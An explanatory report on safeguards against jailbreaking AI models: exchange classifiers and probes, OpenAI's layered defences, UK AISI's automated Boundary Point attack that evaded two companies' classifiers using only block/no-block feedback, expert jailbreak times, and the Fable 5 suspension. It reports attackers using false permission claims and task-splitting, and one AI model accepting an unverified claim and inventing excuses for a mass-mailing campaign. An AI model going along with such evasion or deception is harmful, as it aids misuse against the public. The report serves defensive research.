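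Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (*Constitutional Classifiers++*, 2026) therefore use an "exchange classifier", which reads the reply together with the message. This took about 50% more computation than the old pair of classifiers, so they put a check that needs less computation in front of it. In the final system, a probe screens every exchange using activations that the main model already computes. It passes suspicious exchanges to a second stage, which combines a probe with a separate classifier. A false alarm in the first stage leads only to another check, so the first stage can be very sensitive without annoying users.

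To keep a single odd token from setting off a probe, training averages its raw scores $z$ over the last $M$ tokens:

$$\bar z_t=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1}z_{t-k}$$

Suppose four successive tokens have scores of −3, −2, 6 and −3. The third score alone corresponds to a 99.8% probability of harm, but the average of the four is −0.5, which corresponds to 38%.

According to Anthropic, the final system adds roughly 1% to the computation required when applied to Claude Opus 4 traffic. During a month on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, it would have refused 0.05% of harmless requests. At that rate, a service that receives a million harmless requests a day would wrongly refuse 500 of them, compared with 3,800 at the old rate.

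Paid testers provided the evidence that it is also more secure. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer at least six of eight weapons questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Test queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
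| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 |
| Two stages, without probes | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |
| Final system, with probes | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 |

The trend is encouraging, but the counts are small. If the final system had been as weak as the 2025 design, 198,000 queries would have produced 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and the chance of finding at most one would have been about 12%. The questions and payments also changed between some of the tests.

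Testers found no universal jailbreak of the final system in 1,700 hours. Participants in the paid programme also found none in the two-stage system without probes, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and a lot of effort. A bounty programme may therefore find nothing only because its participants lack the skill or the tools.

### OpenAI's safeguards

OpenAI has built similar layers of defence. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) reports that the two larger GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, run with classifiers that read their activations and can stop an answer partway through. Other systems scan certain conversations in real time or look for unsafe patterns across several conversations. OpenAI also spent more than 700,000 GPU hours searching automatically for universal jailbreaks, equivalent to running one A100 data-centre chip for 80 years.

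Sol's safeguards against cyberattacks block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. That figure doesn't measure how much of the blocked activity was misuse. OpenAI acknowledges that the safeguards can obstruct harmless users, and lets them retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model.

Refusals are still one layer of defence. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its newer model Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI applies stricter settings to accounts it considers high-risk.

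### An automated attack on two leading classifiers

The strongest evidence that optimised strings still threaten deployed systems comes from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body whose staff attack companies' safeguards so that the companies can fix them. In February 2026, UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported that an automated attack using random-looking strings had got past Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. The attacker needed to know only whether the service had blocked each message, and did not need weights, gradients or confidence scores. UK AISI withheld the strings, the code and some details of the method.

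| Result | Anthropic's classifiers | OpenAI's input classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Queries used | 660,000 | 800,000 |
| Cost | $330 | $210 |
| Average score on new questions | 25.5% | 75.6% |
| Best score in 50 tries | 39.9% | 94.3% |

The scores measure how well the answers covered specific technical details of biological misuse. The strings were universal, since they worked on these questions even though UK AISI had not used them in the search. More careful prompting raised the average score against Anthropic's system to 68%. Adding random strings, in the manner of Best-of-N, failed even against basic classifiers, so the success came from optimisation, not just the number of tries.

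Earlier automated attacks on such systems had needed more help from people. In one that Anthropic had described, the American and British institutes started with a weaker jailbreak and improved it automatically. Anthropic and OpenAI both confirmed that they knew of no earlier attack on their classifiers that was this automated.

The low prices exclude most of the work. UK AISI spent months developing the method, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with UK AISI's help. The attack defeats only the classifier, so UK AISI added a simple human-written jailbreak, which it describes as much easier to find, to get the main model to answer.

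The main caveat is that the companies had exempted UK AISI's accounts from bans. On ordinary accounts, so many blocked messages would probably have led to a ban long before the search finished.

### Monitoring across many queries

UK AISI doubts that better classifiers alone can solve the problem, because an attacker can run the search again on each new version. It advises companies to look for suspicious patterns across many interactions instead of judging each one separately. The attack requires hundreds of thousands of messages, so it stands out even if no single message looks suspicious.

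An invented example shows how strongly account closures can favour the defender. Suppose the service blocks half of an attacker's 660,000 messages and closes any account with ten blocked messages in a month. The attacker would use up 33,000 accounts, which would probably cost far more than the queries. If the service wrongly blocks 0.05% of harmless messages, a harmless user who sends 3,000 messages a month would have 1.5 blocked on average. If the errors are independent, that user's chance of having ten or more blocked in a month is about four in a million.

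In practice, the errors would not be independent. A chemist or a security engineer might trigger the same false alarm every day, so a company would do better to review such accounts before closing them.

Both companies developed measures against this attack and continued to test them with UK AISI. Monitoring also requires a company to keep records. In June 2026, Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it keeps customer data for its model Claude Fable 5 for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, and that this policy harms its relations with customers.

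### How long experts need

UK AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, but some now take much longer to find. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares two leading models released six months apart. An expert used a publicly known attack to break the older model's safeguards against biological misuse in 10 minutes. Breaking the newer model's safeguards took more than seven hours and required a new attack.

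This progress is uneven. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), by the head of the institute's red team, describes one model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful requests. For recent models from different companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. Models with public weights are much easier to attack because users can remove the refusals and switch off any classifiers.

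Davies attributes the gains to the companies' investment in safeguards rather than to more intelligent models. In data from a public competition, a model's score on difficult science questions explained only about 10% of the variation in its resistance to attack.

Later results fit this pattern. The Decoder reported that UK AISI needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but UK AISI could not verify how well the final version worked. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) gives about the same time for OpenAI's newest chatbot, probably from the same test. According to the security company Penligent, UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of tests before GPT-5.6 launched, some within hours.

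These are the times taken by experts, who often have privileged access. For a test of its biology safeguards, OpenAI gave UK AISI unreleased prototypes, model versions with some protections removed, and access to its safety monitors' reasoning. An outsider would probably need much longer, unless someone had already published a jailbreak that still worked.

Newer models seem to resist copied attacks better. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) tested successive Claude models against jailbreaks catalogued by 0DIN, which offers a scanner for such tests. The number that still worked fell from 130 on Opus 4.7 to 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The test was static, and the Fable 5 count is a minimum because Anthropic suspended access to the model before testing was complete.

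### What attackers' own logs contain

Much simpler methods have often been enough for criminals. In August 2026, Cisco Talos, the network company's security research group, published *Keep going bro, you've got this*, a study of attackers' chat logs and coding sessions with AI. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) adds that the hackers had accidentally exposed these files online and mostly used closed models.

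Talos found that in most cases the user claimed to have permission, for example as the equipment's owner or a bug bounty participant, and the model complied. Some users split a harmful project into tasks that each looked harmless. Talos found no sophisticated encoding or other technical tricks.

One man wanted to email millions of addresses, many of which appeared to come from other companies' customer lists. The AI model first warned that the messages were close to phishing. When he claimed the recipients were former users of his own service, it accepted this without evidence and invented an explanation for the other companies' names in his files.

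Refusals caused some attackers trouble. A novice building a tool to overload websites had to argue with the model repeatedly, even though it had already supplied a basic version. Another attacker spent a long time trying to persuade a model to probe apps on the messaging service Telegram, then switched to an uncensored model, which did the work without refusing.

The logs are good evidence that much cybercrime doesn't require adversarial suffixes, but they can't show how rare suffixes are. They come from people who carelessly exposed them, and attackers with the skill to run an optimised search may be better at hiding their files. The search would normally run in separate software, so a chat log might contain only the finished string. If a classifier stopped an attacker at the first message, there would also be little for Talos to find.

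Cybercrime is also a special case because security professionals make many of the same requests for legitimate reasons, so a claim of permission is believable. The same claim would be much less believable in a request to make nerve gas, and the strongest safeguards cover subjects like that. As companies extend those safeguards to cyberattacks, simple excuses may work less often, which would give criminals more reason to try technical attacks.

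### The June 2026 order on Claude Fable 5

The jailbreak with the largest political consequences so far also seems to have involved no strange text. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use, but much stronger safeguards. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality immediately, so it disabled both models for everyone.

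The government's letter gave no details of its concern. On the day of the order, Anthropic wrote that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially involved asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

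Anthropic argued that this was routine defensive work. In its tests, many less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in this conclusion, but it also wrote that US Commerce Department testers had agreed its safeguards were extraordinarily strong. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), a report for the German broadcaster DW.

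By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It also flagged harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. These false alarms are hard to avoid when the attack is a request to fix code, since a criminal and the program's owner can use the same words. Fable 5's classifiers already had a deliberately wide "safety margin", meaning they blocked many requests that were probably harmless to miss fewer dangerous ones.

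The dispute also showed that companies and governments had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic proposed a draft scale from 0 to 4, developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The score depends on how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others could find it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores zero, whatever its other features. Going by Anthropic's own account, the June jailbreak would probably have scored zero.
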